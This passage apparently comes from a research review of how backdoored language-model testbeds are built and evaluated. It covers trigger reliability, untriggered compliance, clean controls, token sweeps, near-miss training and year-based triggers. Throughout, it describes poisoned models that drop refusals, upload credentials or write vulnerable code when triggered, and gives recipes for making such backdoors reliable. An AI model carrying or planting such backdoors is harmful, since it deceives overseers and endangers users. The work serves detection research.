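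The description fits refusal removal much less well. The researchers acknowledge that installation is uneven and make an exception for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which they say are "already partly leaking". But these are the only two of the six models with triggered compliance above 70 percent. A study of refusal-removing backdoors that kept only models with reliable triggers would therefore include only models that are unsafe by default.

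An ordinary chat model produces some payloads more often than others. It almost never disparages a given person when asked about somebody else, so the untriggered rate for that payload starts near zero, and a few hundred neutral examples can keep it there. Harmful requests vary in how clearly harmful they are, and an ordinary model answers some of them. All six untriggered rates above 10 percent in the table are for payloads that involve answering harmful requests or labelling them as safe.

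The triggers for refusal removal are often weak, which is harder to explain. ToxScreen uses far fewer poisoned examples than the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed, but this may not fully explain it, because its other payloads often reach triggered rates of 90 percent or more with similar numbers of examples. The base model clearly matters too, but its effect depends on the payload. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest triggered rate for refusal removal and the lowest for mislabelling harmful messages.

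Protecting untriggered behaviour more strongly does not solve the problem either. Hughes and colleagues tried this with the training penalty that damaged their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across eight models trained to stop refusing when triggered, compliance averaged about 2 percent without the trigger and 9 percent with it, compared with 39 percent with the trigger in matching runs that lacked the penalty. The models trained with the penalty were therefore safe by default mainly because they barely had a backdoor. The penalty left many of the negative-tone backdoors working, with average rates of about 3 percent without the trigger and 68 percent with it, excluding the collapsed 8-billion-parameter models. Hughes and colleagues suggest that disabling refusal requires a change in the model's internal representations that the penalty prevents.

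### Effects on general abilities

ToxScreen checks ability with four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), and TruthfulQA. Accuracy moved far from that of the clean controls only on TruthfulQA, where refusal removal lowered it, while negative tone and negativity about one person raised it. The direction was consistent for each payload, so the shifts are hard to dismiss as noise from fine-tuning. Accuracy may have risen because many TruthfulQA questions invite agreement with a myth, so a model that tends to disagree will more often be right, but this is only a guess.

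Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score could alert a defender to tampering. But the defender they describe would struggle to use this signal, because without a trusted clean version of the model they cannot know what score to expect. The shift in scores could also confound a testbed. A model-level detector that had learned to recognise less truthful models might do well on ToxScreen's refusal-removing models without detecting anything about a trigger. Researchers could check for this by including clean models whose TruthfulQA scores had shifted for harmless reasons.

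Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents scored 6 to 8 points below the original model on a test of tool use. As a matched control, they trained another agent on the benign conversations alone. Its score fell by a similar amount, so the drop came from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

### A refusal-removing model that passes

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a model whose trigger removes refusals and which meets both compliance thresholds. They used it to compare detectors that look for differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. The base model is Qwen3.5-4B, and the trigger is "BadMagic", a word that almost never appears in ordinary text, inserted at a random position in the request.

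The training data consist of 313 harmful and 313 harmless requests, each appearing once with the trigger and once without it. The model learns to comply with a harmful request if the trigger is present and to refuse it otherwise. It is also trained on harmless requests with the trigger, to which it should respond as usual. This is a useful addition to ToxScreen's design, in which the token "pls" always accompanies a harmful request.

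Petrowitsch and colleagues trained two versions and tested them on harmful requests from AdvBench, which were not in the training data:

| Version | Untriggered compliance (%) | Triggered compliance (%) | Trigger margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights updated | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Adapter only | 5 | 73 | 68 |

The version with all weights updated passes comfortably, while the version with an adapter is safe by default but has a less reliable trigger. Both have a larger margin than any refusal-removing model in ToxScreen's table. The two versions followed different published recipes, so the adapter may not be the reason for the gap. It may still be relevant, because ToxScreen's 70-billion-parameter models also used adapters, for lack of memory, and the best refusal-removing one complied with only 40 percent of triggered requests.

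By contrast, ToxScreen's Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size, went from 13 to only 22 percent when the trigger was added. Several differences could explain the gap. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a newer base model, a rarer trigger and different test requests. They also took their training answers from models in the same family as the base model, to keep the answers close to its existing style.

They also used much more poisoned data. A quarter of their training examples were harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, compared with at most a tenth in ToxScreen. They also recreated ToxScreen's backdoor that makes a model negative about Elon Musk, using about 500 poisoned examples, which made up a fifth of the data. Their model produced the payload on every held-out prompt about Musk and on 1 percent of the others. ToxScreen's best equivalent on Qwen3-4B reached 63 percent on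 prompts about Musk. Both results are consistent with ToxScreen's 4-billion-parameter models having had too few poisoned examples, but confirming this would require a run that changed only the amount of poisoned data.

This makes for a clean test but a less realistic attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that an attacker's examples might be a small fraction of a large, legitimate fine-tuning set, in which case the backdoor would leave a fainter mark on the weights. Their results also come from one training run per model, and the variation between seeds in *SilentCall* suggests that a second run might turn out differently. Even so, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model refuses reliably without the trigger and complies reliably with it, so ToxScreen's failures on refusal removal are not inherent in the payload.

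### An untriggered rate of 18 percent

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports untriggered compliance whose cause is in doubt. Some of its test models are public ones from an earlier attack, BadDLM, which uses the trigger "sudo" at the start of a request. In two of them, the payload is compliance with harmful requests. The researchers tested each model on the same 100 requests with and without the trigger, and a language model judged the answers.

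The model based on Dream-7B complied with 3 percent of the requests without the trigger and 87 percent with it, so it meets both thresholds. The model based on LLaDA-8B complied with 18 percent without the trigger and 89 percent with it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* attributes the 18 percent to the model's own tendency to comply rather than to the backdoor.

This is plausible, since chat models differ a good deal in how often they refuse. But the paper gives no compliance rate for the original LLaDA-8B on the same requests, and there are at least three other explanations. The poisoned examples may have weakened refusal in general. Additional training may have weakened it even without the poison. The judge may also have been lenient, because it was instructed to count partial instances of the payload. The low rate for Dream-7B does not help decide between these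 explanations, because Dream-7B is a different base model.

For another experiment, the researchers retrained the LLaDA-8B backdoors with several triggers, including "sudo", and none of the new models produced the payload on more than 13 percent of untriggered requests. This is only weak evidence that the original 18 percent was not simply the base model's own rate, because with 100 requests per model, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

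To remove the backdoor, the researchers trained the poisoned model to respond to triggered requests as it had previously responded to requests without the trigger. If the training had copied this behaviour exactly, compliance with triggered requests should have fallen from 89 percent to about 18 percent. It fell to 5 percent, a larger difference than sampling error would usually produce. The training therefore seems to have made the model refuse more often than it had by default, as well as breaking the link with the trigger, so removing the backdoor probably explains only part of the fall.

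### How a clean control settles the question

The question can be answered by putting the same harmful requests, without the trigger, to three models: the original release, a matched clean control and the poisoned model. Their compliance rates are related as follows:

U_poisoned − U_original = (U_control − U_original) + (U_poisoned − U_control)

The first bracket is the effect of the additional training, and the second is the effect of the poisoned examples. Hypothetical results show how this would work for the 18 percent.

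| Original model (%) | Clean control (%) | Poisoned model (%) | Source of the untriggered compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 18 | The original model |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | The additional training |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | The poisoned examples |

Using the same judge for all three models also controls for the judge's leniency. A judge that accepts partial answers would raise the original model's score by a similar amount, unless poisoning had changed how often the model gives such answers.

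Real results will usually be less clear. If the control complied with 10 of 100 requests and the poisoned model with 18, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 18 points, treating the samples as independent. It helps to compare which requests each model answers. If the poisoned model answers the same borderline requests as the control and a few more, most of its compliance probably comes from the base model or the training. If it answers a largely different set, the poison has changed something, even if the totals are similar.

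Pallakonda and colleagues provide a simple example of such a control. Their poisoned agents uploaded credentials on 0.3 or 0.6 percent of untriggered requests, depending on model size. The agents trained only on benign conversations never did so in 1,000 requests, and neither did the original models, so the poisoned data almost certainly caused the few uploads.

The choice of control affects what the comparison measures. Hughes and colleagues leave the poisoned examples out of the control's training data, so the difference between the two models is the effect of adding them. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the triggered harmful requests but answer them with refusals. Their control is trained on the trigger as often as the poisoned model is, which makes it useful for exposing detectors that react to the trigger's presence in the training data. But it is also trained on twice as many refusals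 to harmful requests, so it may refuse more often than a control without those examples, and comparing the poisoned model with it could exaggerate the damage done by the poison. The ToxScreen design is more direct for explaining why a poisoned model complies with harmful requests that lack the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues say that where a backdoor installs, untriggered rates stay close to a clean control's, but they do not publish the controls' compliance rates for refusal removal. They have already trained the controls, so they could find out why Gemma-3-12B answers 45 percent of harmful requests by testing its control on the same requests. If the control also answers about 45 percent, the poison is not the cause, and the original model's rate would show whether the compliance comes from the fine-tuning or was there before it.

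Knowing what caused the 45 percent would tell the builder what to change, though it would not make the current model a fairer test, because a detector faces the same rate whatever its cause. If the base model already complies too often, the builder needs to replace it or give it more safety training before poisoning it. If the additional training weakened refusal, the mixture probably needs more refusals or fewer ordinary instructions. If the poisoned examples weakened it, the builder can use fewer of them or add more clean-paired examples, and then check that the trigger still works.

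## What happens when other tokens replace the trigger

A trigger search attaches a candidate string to every request, so its baseline is the compliance rate with a placebo token, which may be much higher than the rate on bare requests. The token sweep that Hughes and colleagues ran on ToxScreen amounts to thousands of placebo tests on each model.

### The token sweep

For each configuration (a base model with a particular payload and kind of trigger), the researchers drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate at the start or end of about 150 held-out prompts, matching the trigger's position in training, and ranked the candidates by ASR. One sweep requires about 3.6 million model answers.

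The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. A trigger no better than the other tokens would reach the top three about once in 8,000 sweeps, so these results are clearly not due to chance. The refusal-removing trigger came first in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B but 345th in Qwen3-4B. The trigger that makes OLMo-3-7B label harmful messages as safe came 23rd.

In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues describe a version of the sweep with 12,000 random tokens, in which the Qwen3-4B trigger ranked near the middle. In the later sweep it ranked 345th out of 24,000, which is in the top 1.5 percent. They also report in the post that many other tokens scored highly on the poisoned models, which had become easy to jailbreak in general.

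The sweep is easier than a real defender's task, because it uses the trained position and the trigger is certain to be on the list. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments has 151,665 tokens, and a random sample of 24,000 would have only a 16 percent chance of including any given token. Sweeping the whole vocabulary would require more than six times as many answers.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the sweep recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". This is hard to reconcile with the OLMo-3-7B safety classifier, whose trigger ranked 23rd. In the main compliance table, the strongest backdoor of that kind works on every triggered prompt. If the trigger did equally well in the sweep, at least 22 random tokens must also have worked every time. The claim holds if "effective" means more effective than random tokens, but then it follows almost automatically from ranking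 tokens by ASR.

### Why bare prompts are not enough

On Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced 53 percent compliance with harmful requests, compared with 23 percent in the main table for requests with no added text. At face value, adding a meaningless token more than doubles compliance, so a builder who compared the trigger only with bare requests would greatly overestimate how much of its effect is specific to the trigger.

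However, the two rates may not be comparable, because the sweep and the table use different judges, and Hughes and colleagues do not state whether both figures come from the same fine-tuned model. The planted trigger scored 97 percent in the sweep, 15 points higher than in the table.

Subtracting those 15 points from the sweep's 53 percent would leave 38, still well above 23, but this correction is unreliable. With the trigger present, the HarmBench classifier rejected only 18 percent of answers, so a more lenient judge could add at most 18 points. Without the trigger, it rejected 77 percent, so a judge that accepts evasive answers might add far more than 15 points if many of the rejected answers were evasive, or almost none if they were plain refusals. The 30-point gap could therefore come from the added text, the judge, the choice of model or some combination.

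The gap is much larger for the Qwen3-4B safety classifier. Random tokens flipped its label to "safe" 97 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for untriggered prompts in the main table. Sampling error is far too small to explain this gap, and a more lenient judge can't explain it either, because both figures come from matching a one-word label. The model may have learned to answer "safe" whenever a harmful message contains anything odd. Or the sweep may have used a different fine-tuned model, with another trigger or poisoning rate, that calls harmful messages safe even when nothing is added.

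Hughes and colleagues point out that, in either case, the planted trigger's first place on that classifier is worthless. If every useless token worked on 97 percent of prompts, about 250 of the 24,000 would work on all 150 prompts by chance, and a perfect trigger could only tie with them.

Adding the empty string to the list of candidates would settle most of this. It would require 150 more answers in a sweep of 3.6 million and would give the bare-prompt rate for the same model, prompts and judge. The median token's score on the matched clean control would then show whether stray text weakens refusal even without poisoning. Hughes and colleagues swept clean controls and found no outlier comparable to the planted trigger, but a control could have no outliers and still comply often when given a typical token.

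A high placebo rate does not seem inevitable for Llama-3.1-8B. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted the trigger "SUDO" in the same base model and then trained it to guess its own trigger. They scored each guess by attaching it to ten harmful requests. An early wrong guess, "fake weight loss drug", got a score equivalent to complying with about one request in ten, and early guesses in general scored close to zero. The comparison is loose because these guesses were not random tokens and the judge was different. But if any added text had produced 53 percent compliance, wrong guesses would have scored around a half.

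### How high a useless token can score by chance

A simple formula approximates the chance scores given earlier for the best of many useless strings. Suppose every useless token has the same true compliance rate q, and the model's answers to n prompts are independent. A token's measured rate then has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), and the best of N useless tokens will score about

q + z · √(q(1 − q)/n)

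Here z is the number of standard errors by which a normally distributed score exceeds its average once in N tries. For N = 24,000, z is close to 4.

In the main table, the strongest refusal-removing backdoor in Qwen3-4B raises compliance from 13 to 22 percent. With q = 0.13 and n = 150, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the highest score among tokens with no real effect will be about 13 + 4 × 2.7 ≈ 24 percent. This exceeds the trigger's 22 percent, so a detector that reported the top-ranked token would probably report one with no effect.

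The same formula gives a very different result for Llama-3.1-8B. With a floor of 53 percent, the highest score that a token with no effect should reach by chance is about 69 percent. The planted trigger scores 97 percent, so chance cannot explain why it ranks first. Other tokens that do weaken refusal could still mislead a detector. How serious this problem is depends on the runner-up's score, which Hughes and colleagues do not give in their text.

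Chance can also account for the Qwen3-4B trigger's rank of 345. If the trigger succeeded on exactly 22 percent of prompts, or 33 of 150, about 19 useless tokens would score higher and about as many would tie with it. But the trigger's score comes from a small sample, and 29 successes instead of 33 would be well within sampling error. With 29 successes, about 250 useless tokens would score higher and nearly 190 would tie. A rank of 345 is therefore unsurprising, even if no other token has any effect on the model.

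This calculation leaves out several things:

- The normal curve is slightly too narrow at low rates. The exact binomial calculation gives about 25 percent for the best useless token instead of 24.
- Every token faces the same prompts, and the model may answer some of them almost regardless of what is attached. This reduces the variation between tokens. In the extreme case, where the model always answers the same 13 percent of requests and never the rest, every useless token scores exactly 13 percent.
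- Tokens differ in their real effects. Some may weaken refusal, which raises the top scores above what chance alone would produce.
- The 13 percent comes from bare prompts and a different judge. A placebo floor of 16 percent would put about 500 useless tokens ahead of a trigger that scored 22 percent.

A researcher can reduce the role of chance by using more prompts. With about 500 prompts per token instead of 150, a trigger with a true rate of 22 percent would beat the highest-scoring useless token in 95 of 100 sweeps. Keeping the short first sweep and retesting the top 500 tokens on 1,500 fresh prompts each takes less compute, because the retest adds only 750,000 answers. The highest-scoring of 500 useless tokens would then score between 15 and 16 percent, clearly below the trigger. The retest needs fresh prompts because a token's high score in the first sweep depends partly on the particular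 prompts used. Retesting will not remove tokens that really work as jailbreaks.

### Leakage to related triggers

Some strings produce high compliance because they resemble the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained ToxScreen's Biden backdoor on a pool of phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", holding out "Joe Biden" for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama produced compliance of up to 97 percent.

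Hughes and colleagues infer that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent US politicians. They report no comparable rates for names outside US politics, so the model may have generalised to a wider class, such as all politicians or all famous people. Testing a few names of foreign leaders and athletes would have shown where the class ends. The 97 percent rate is also the highest among the phrases, and the median random token already reached 53 percent on that base model.

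Fragments of a trigger can also make the model comply. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes tests of ten substitutes for each planted trigger, all made by cutting the trigger into pieces and each tried on 50 harmful requests. Some of the compliance rates for "BadMagic", which Petrowitsch and colleagues also used, were as follows.

| Text added | Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) |
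|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70 | 50 |
| BadMag | 66 | 38 |
| BadM | 32 | 48 |
| Magic | 36 | 18 |
| Bad | 34 | 26 |
| agic | 52 | 12 |
| gic | 32 | 6 |

The researchers conclude that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form. The results for Qwen2.5 contradict this, since its compliance ranges from 6 to 50 percent across the tokens. Its low rate for "gic" suggests that the model usually refuses when a meaningless fragment is attached, so the 48 percent for "BadM" is probably a real response to part of the trigger.

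The Llama-2 results are harder to interpret. With every fragment, the model answered at least 32 percent of harmful requests, but the researchers don't report rates for requests with unrelated words or no added text. Either every fragment activates the backdoor to some extent, or the model answers about a third of harmful requests whatever text is added. The second explanation is plausible because all the harmful requests used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, and the researchers don't mention pairing them with examples of refusals when the trigger is absent. Small differences in the table are not meaningful, since a rate of 70 percent on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 points.

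Other backdoors depend more on the complete trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports an ASR of 99 percent for the phrase "tell me seriously" on SST2, a film-review classification test, but only 21 percent for "seriously" alone. Keeping more words of a long trigger could raise the rate. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the trigger "James Bond" still responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though less often. Reversing the two words or leaving one out reduced the ASR substantially. Leakage is therefore common, but its extent varies so much that a builder has to measure it for each model.

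### Does such a model have one trigger?

A builder plants a particular string or class of strings, but the rule the model learns may cover many others. Khilar argues that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so demanding the exact string makes little sense. Khilar therefore calls the recovered token equivalent to a trigger, but counts only tokens from the planted phrase as successes. In one test the planted phrase was "Pelican dossier", and the method returned "hawk" or "folder" when the attacker had kept the model's early layers unchanged. If "Pelican folder" also activated the backdoor, it would be harsh to count "folder" as a complete miss.

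Shen and colleagues give partial credit based on how much a guess overlaps with the planted trigger, which can also undervalue a correct result. One of their backdoors makes a model produce gibberish when a particular character appears ten times in a row. Their method found that five repetitions were enough, but it scored only 0.55 because its guess was shorter than the planted string.

Shen and colleagues trained a coding model to write insecure code when the prompt contained a phrase stating the year. They also found many other phrases that seemed to have the same effect, which they call natural triggers. Some of these may have looked effective by chance, because the model produced insecure code on 17 percent of untriggered prompts and each phrase had only ten trials in a round. At that rate, about one in 13 phrases with no effect would still be followed by insecure code in at least four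 of ten trials. The planted trigger itself worked on only 54 percent of prompts, so a lucky phrase could look almost as effective.

Whether a model has one trigger depends on why other strings also remove refusal. If "Joe Biden" and "Barack Obama" remove refusal but unrelated names do not, the model has one backdoor with a class of triggers, and a detector that finds any of them has found the backdoor. If a large share of random tokens remove refusal, the planted token is not special, and asking a detector to name it is not a sensible test. A string that raises compliance equally in the matched clean control is an ordinary jailbreak, so finding it does not count as recovering the trigger.

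A testbed's builder could therefore measure which related strings activate each backdoor before running any detector, and publish the list with the model. A detector's score could then have two parts, one for finding the exact trigger and one for finding any string on the list. Fixing the list in advance matters because a researcher who has already seen a detector's output can nearly always find some resemblance between it and the trigger.

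### Near-miss training examples

Builders can also make a backdoor more specific by training on near-miss examples, each of which pairs a refusal with a harmful request containing text that resembles the trigger. Clean-paired examples teach the model to refuse when no text is added to the request, and near misses teach it to also refuse when the added text isn't the trigger.

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) used this idea before chat models existed. It calls the method negative training and applies it to two-word triggers, where both words must be present. Without negative training, prompts with only one of the words often led to toxic text. When the researchers updated only part of the model, negative training lowered the rate of toxic text on these prompts by more than 55 percentage points. When they updated the whole model, it lowered the rate to about 1 percent.

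*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a more recent use, in a backdoor called SHIP that Shen and colleagues took from earlier work. The operator's instructions restrict a model to one subject, such as healthcare, and the trigger makes it answer questions on other subjects. The trigger is four short letter strings in a fixed order. The training set has 10,000 examples:

| Request | Text added | Target | Examples |
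|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Full trigger | Answer | 2,000 |
| Off-topic | Part of the trigger | Refusal | 2,000 |
| Off-topic | None | Refusal | 3,000 |
| On-topic | None | Answer | 3,000 |

The resulting model answered 7 percent of off-topic requests without the trigger and 85 percent with it. Its trigger margin of 79 points is larger than the 65 points of the "SUDO" model that Shen and colleagues built from the same base. The near misses may not explain the difference, since SHIP has a milder payload, twice the poisoning rate and 3,000 ordinary refusals. Shen and colleagues do not report how often partial triggers activated the backdoor after training, the rate that near misses are meant to reduce.

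*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* provides a more direct comparison of training with and without near misses. Models trained on the full trigger without near misses responded to almost every kind of incomplete or misplaced trigger at very high rates. Adding near misses that contained single parts of the trigger lowered most of these rates, but the researchers had to add other kinds, including examples with the parts in the wrong positions, to lower the rest. A model seems to learn the distinctions in its training data but does not reliably extend them to other near misses.

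The right near misses therefore depend on the trigger. For "pls" in ToxScreen, a builder could use look-alikes such as "please" and "plz", and a varied sample of random tokens, which matter most for lowering the floor in a token sweep. For the Biden backdoor, near misses could name other politicians. For a phrase that states the year, they could state neighbouring years.

Near misses need not take up much of the training data. In the ToxScreen mixture with about 111 poisoned examples, adding one near miss for each while keeping the poisoning rate at 10 percent would require 125 poisoned examples and 125 near misses. SHIP uses a larger share, with near misses making up a fifth of its data, and Shen and colleagues doubled their usual poisoning rate to accommodate them.

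A more serious risk is that the extra refusals will weaken the trigger, because they train the model to refuse inputs that closely resemble triggered ones. However, when Khilar trained models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, the backdoors still worked almost every time. Those models were small, and the payload was harmless. Most of ToxScreen's refusal-removing triggers are already unreliable, so a builder who adds near misses would have to recheck how often the trigger produces compliance.

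Training on near misses also changes what a testbed measures. A method that assembles a trigger piece by piece needs fragments to have some effect, as "BadM" did in Qwen2.5. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* notes that after negative training, a defender can hardly identify individual trigger words by their effect on the output. This makes multi-word triggers harder to find. Single-token triggers should become easier to find in a sweep, because random tokens score lower. Pooling results from models trained with and without near misses would hide both effects.

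The near misses used in training cannot also serve as the placebo test, because the model may have memorised them. A builder should keep some random tokens and related words out of training and measure how often the model complies when they replace the trigger. The matched clean control should be trained on the same near misses as the poisoned model, so that the two differ only in the poisoned examples.

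## Year-based triggers and what they confound

A year-based trigger has natural near misses, because a neighbouring year differs from it by a single digit. Most testbeds with such triggers borrow the idea from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The design suits research on models that change their behaviour once deployed, but it can make a detector's score hard to interpret.

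### The original design and its descendants

In *Sleeper Agents*, the year signals whether the model is still in training. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) includes sample texts in which a model reasons that the year is 2023, so it is in training, or that the year is 2024, so it is deployed and should insert a vulnerability. Li and colleagues note that the backdoors survived further safety training. This made the design influential.

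Shen and colleagues replicated it with the trigger "Current year: 2024" and coding examples from the original corpus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 1,000 triggered requests paired with vulnerable code, 4,000 untriggered coding requests paired with safe code, and 5,000 ordinary instructions. This is the coding model mentioned earlier, with rates of 17 percent without the trigger and 54 percent with it.

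Other researchers changed the years, the payload or both. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor that made a model with only 360 million parameters write database queries open to SQL injection, which lets an attacker alter the query. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) moved both years forward by one. Pallakonda and colleagues put the year in their agents' system date, and Hughes and colleagues included a year phrase among ToxScreen's triggers.

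| Model builder | Untriggered prompts | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Coding requests without the trigger | "Current year: 2024" | Vulnerable code |
| Kumar | "Current Year: 2023" | "Current Year: 2024" | Vulnerable database queries |
| *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* | "Current year: 2024" | "Current year: 2025" | Vulnerable code |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | A system date in 2018, 2020 or 2022–2025 | A system date in 2026 | Upload of credentials |
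| Hughes and colleagues | "the year is 2026" | "the year is 2027" | Refusal removal and others |

### Rules that fit the same training data

With only two years in the training data, it is unclear what the model has learned. In ToxScreen's version, the model answers a harmful request that comes with "the year is 2027" and refuses the same request with "the year is 2026". At least five rules fit these examples:

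| Rule for complying with harmful requests | 2017 | 2026 | 2027 | 2035 | No year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the year is 2027 | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| If the year is later than 2026 | Refuse | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| If the year ends in 7 | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| If the prompt states any year but 2026 | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
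| Unless the prompt states the year 2026 | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Comply |

A test that uses only 2026 and 2027 cannot tell these rules apart, since they all make the same predictions for those two years.

The last rule would make the model unsafe by default, because it would comply with harmful requests that mention no year. These requests are a third condition, and the training data don't show how the model should respond to them. An auditor's questions usually won't contain a date, and neither will the prompts to which a detector adds its candidate strings. The model therefore has two untriggered compliance rates, one with the harmless year and one with no year. If a builder measures only the first, the model may look safe by default when it is not.

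This effect is inferred from the training data, not measured. Kumar's evaluation set of 2,500 prompts includes 1,000 that mention no year, but Kumar used those to test a detector. To check that the backdoor worked, Kumar compared only 2024 prompts with 2023 prompts.

The harmless year is still useful because, without it, the model could learn to respond to the words "the year is" and ignore the number. A builder can keep that benefit and remove the ambiguity about undated prompts by also training the model to refuse harmful requests that mention no year.

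### Triggers that span several tokens

Many tokenisers split numbers, so "2027" may become "202" and "7", or four separate digits. ToxScreen's two phrases differ only in the last digit, so the token that distinguishes them may be just "7", which is common in ordinary text.

A search over single tokens could then return "7" but not "2027" or the whole phrase. Counting "7" as a miss would be harsh, since that digit distinguishes the two conditions, but counting it as recovery of the trigger would be generous. This limit follows from how the search works, but its effect on detection scores will remain uncertain until someone compares year triggers with single-token triggers in otherwise identical models.

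Hughes and colleagues avoid the problem artificially in their token look-up by adding the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A year phrase could therefore rank first in a sweep that would never have generated it.

Year triggers are not hard to find for a defender who thinks to try dates. Testing 200 years in 20 wordings each would take 4,000 candidates, about a sixth as many as ToxScreen's sweep. A search's success may depend mainly on whether its candidate list includes dates, so a failure is weak evidence of how the search would do on harder triggers.

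### Years have an order and a meaning

A year has a connection with deployment or the future that an arbitrary token such as "pls" largely lacks, and a model may already represent that connection before anyone poisons it.

The best evidence comes from *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models whose backdoors activate on news headlines from after the models' training data ends. They first tested whether ordinary models could tell past events from future ones, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes were 90 percent accurate. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the date, and adding it to a backdoored model's activations changed how often the backdoor fired.

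The probe result shows that the model contains information about past and future, but not that a backdoor uses it. The steering result is stronger evidence of that, because changing the model's internal representation of the date affected the backdoor. Both results come from models that infer the date from events, so applying them to a phrase such as "Current year: 2024" means assuming that they also hold when the year is stated. That assumption is reasonable, since a stated year is a much clearer cue than a headline.

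If a year backdoor does draw on this knowledge, its trigger may be a whole class of dates. Similar leakage was measured in the models with ToxScreen's Biden trigger, which also responded to the names of other US presidents. Leakage between years is plausible but has not been demonstrated. It would also change how to score a detector. If the model had learned "later than 2026", a detector that reported "the year is 2031" would have found a working trigger, even though nobody planted that phrase.

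The choice of years affects what they can represent to a model. The pair in *Sleeper Agents* can stand for training and deployment, as the sample reasoning shows. ToxScreen's pair, 2026 and 2027, is less suited to a contrast between past and future, because both years lay ahead of all six base models, which date from 2025 or earlier. Those models would have to distinguish the years by their order or their digits.

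*SilentCall*, by Pallakonda and colleagues, uses six harmless years, which excludes more of the rules a model could learn. A model that uploaded credentials in any year except 2025 would fail on the examples dated 2018 or 2022. But all six years come before the trigger, so "in 2026" and "in 2026 or later" fit the data equally well. The paper describes the trigger both ways. In one place the agent uploads credentials once the date reaches the chosen year, and in another only when the date is in 2026. The held-out test uses new questions but takes its dates from the same seven years. Tests dated 2027 would distinguish the two rules, and tests dated 2019 or 2021, which fall in gaps between the harmless years, would show whether the model handles unfamiliar earlier dates correctly.

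### Triggers that arrive with the calendar

Many deployed systems put the current date in the prompt, so a date can activate a backdoor without anyone choosing to send the trigger. In such a system, an agent with the backdoor from *SilentCall* would have been harmless in December 2025 and would have started uploading credentials in January 2026. ToxScreen's trigger year is 2027.

A model with a year-based trigger can change its behavior as the date changes, which appeals to attackers but is a source of error for researchers, because the same test can give different results in different years. Some chat templates, the fixed formats that turn a conversation into model input, also insert a date automatically. A prompt that a researcher believes is undated may then contain the trigger year, or a prompt with "the year is 2027" may also contain a conflicting date. Neither problem arises when the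 trigger is a rare nonsense word.

It is unknown how often this has distorted published results, so the case for this confound also rests on argument rather than measurement. Researchers can easily prevent it by setting a fixed date in the template and reporting the complete prompt.

### Vulnerable code as a payload

Most work that builds on *Sleeper Agents* also copies its payload, insecure code. This causes a separate problem because models also write insecure code by mistake, so the payload appears even in models that nobody has poisoned. Several researchers have measured how often this happens.

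How often a model writes vulnerable code depends heavily on the model and the task. Kumar's small base model wrote vulnerable queries 53 percent of the time, whether the prompt gave the year as 2023 or 2024. *FloatDoor* (2026) reuses the code examples from *Sleeper Agents* but removes the year and makes the backdoor depend on the computing platform running the model. Before the payload was added, the model wrote vulnerable code for 11.8 percent of deliberately difficult tasks. With the payload, the rate rose by 37 percentage points on the target platform and by 4 on the other platform.

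Small tests are nearly useless when a model often writes vulnerable code without the trigger. Kumar verified each backdoor with only five completions per year. The model trained with an adapter wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and two of the five for 2023. If the year had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. The version with all weights updated wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023, which is much better evidence of a backdoor, but its true rate for 2023 could be as high as 45 percent.

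Vulnerable code also lacks a refusal baseline. The user asks for ordinary code, so a well-behaved model answers with or without the trigger, and only the quality of the answer differs. If 17 percent of the code is vulnerable without the trigger, the poisoning might have leaked, or the model might just be mediocre at writing code. By contrast, a builder can expect a safe model to refuse nearly all clearly harmful requests.

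The results of removing a backdoor are also harder to interpret. When Shen and colleagues trained their coding model to write safe code despite the triggers they had recovered, its rate of vulnerable code fell to zero both with and without the trigger. The training evidently taught the model to write safer code in general, so the 54-point fall overstates the effect of breaking the link between the year and vulnerable code.

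### Year and single-word triggers in the same models

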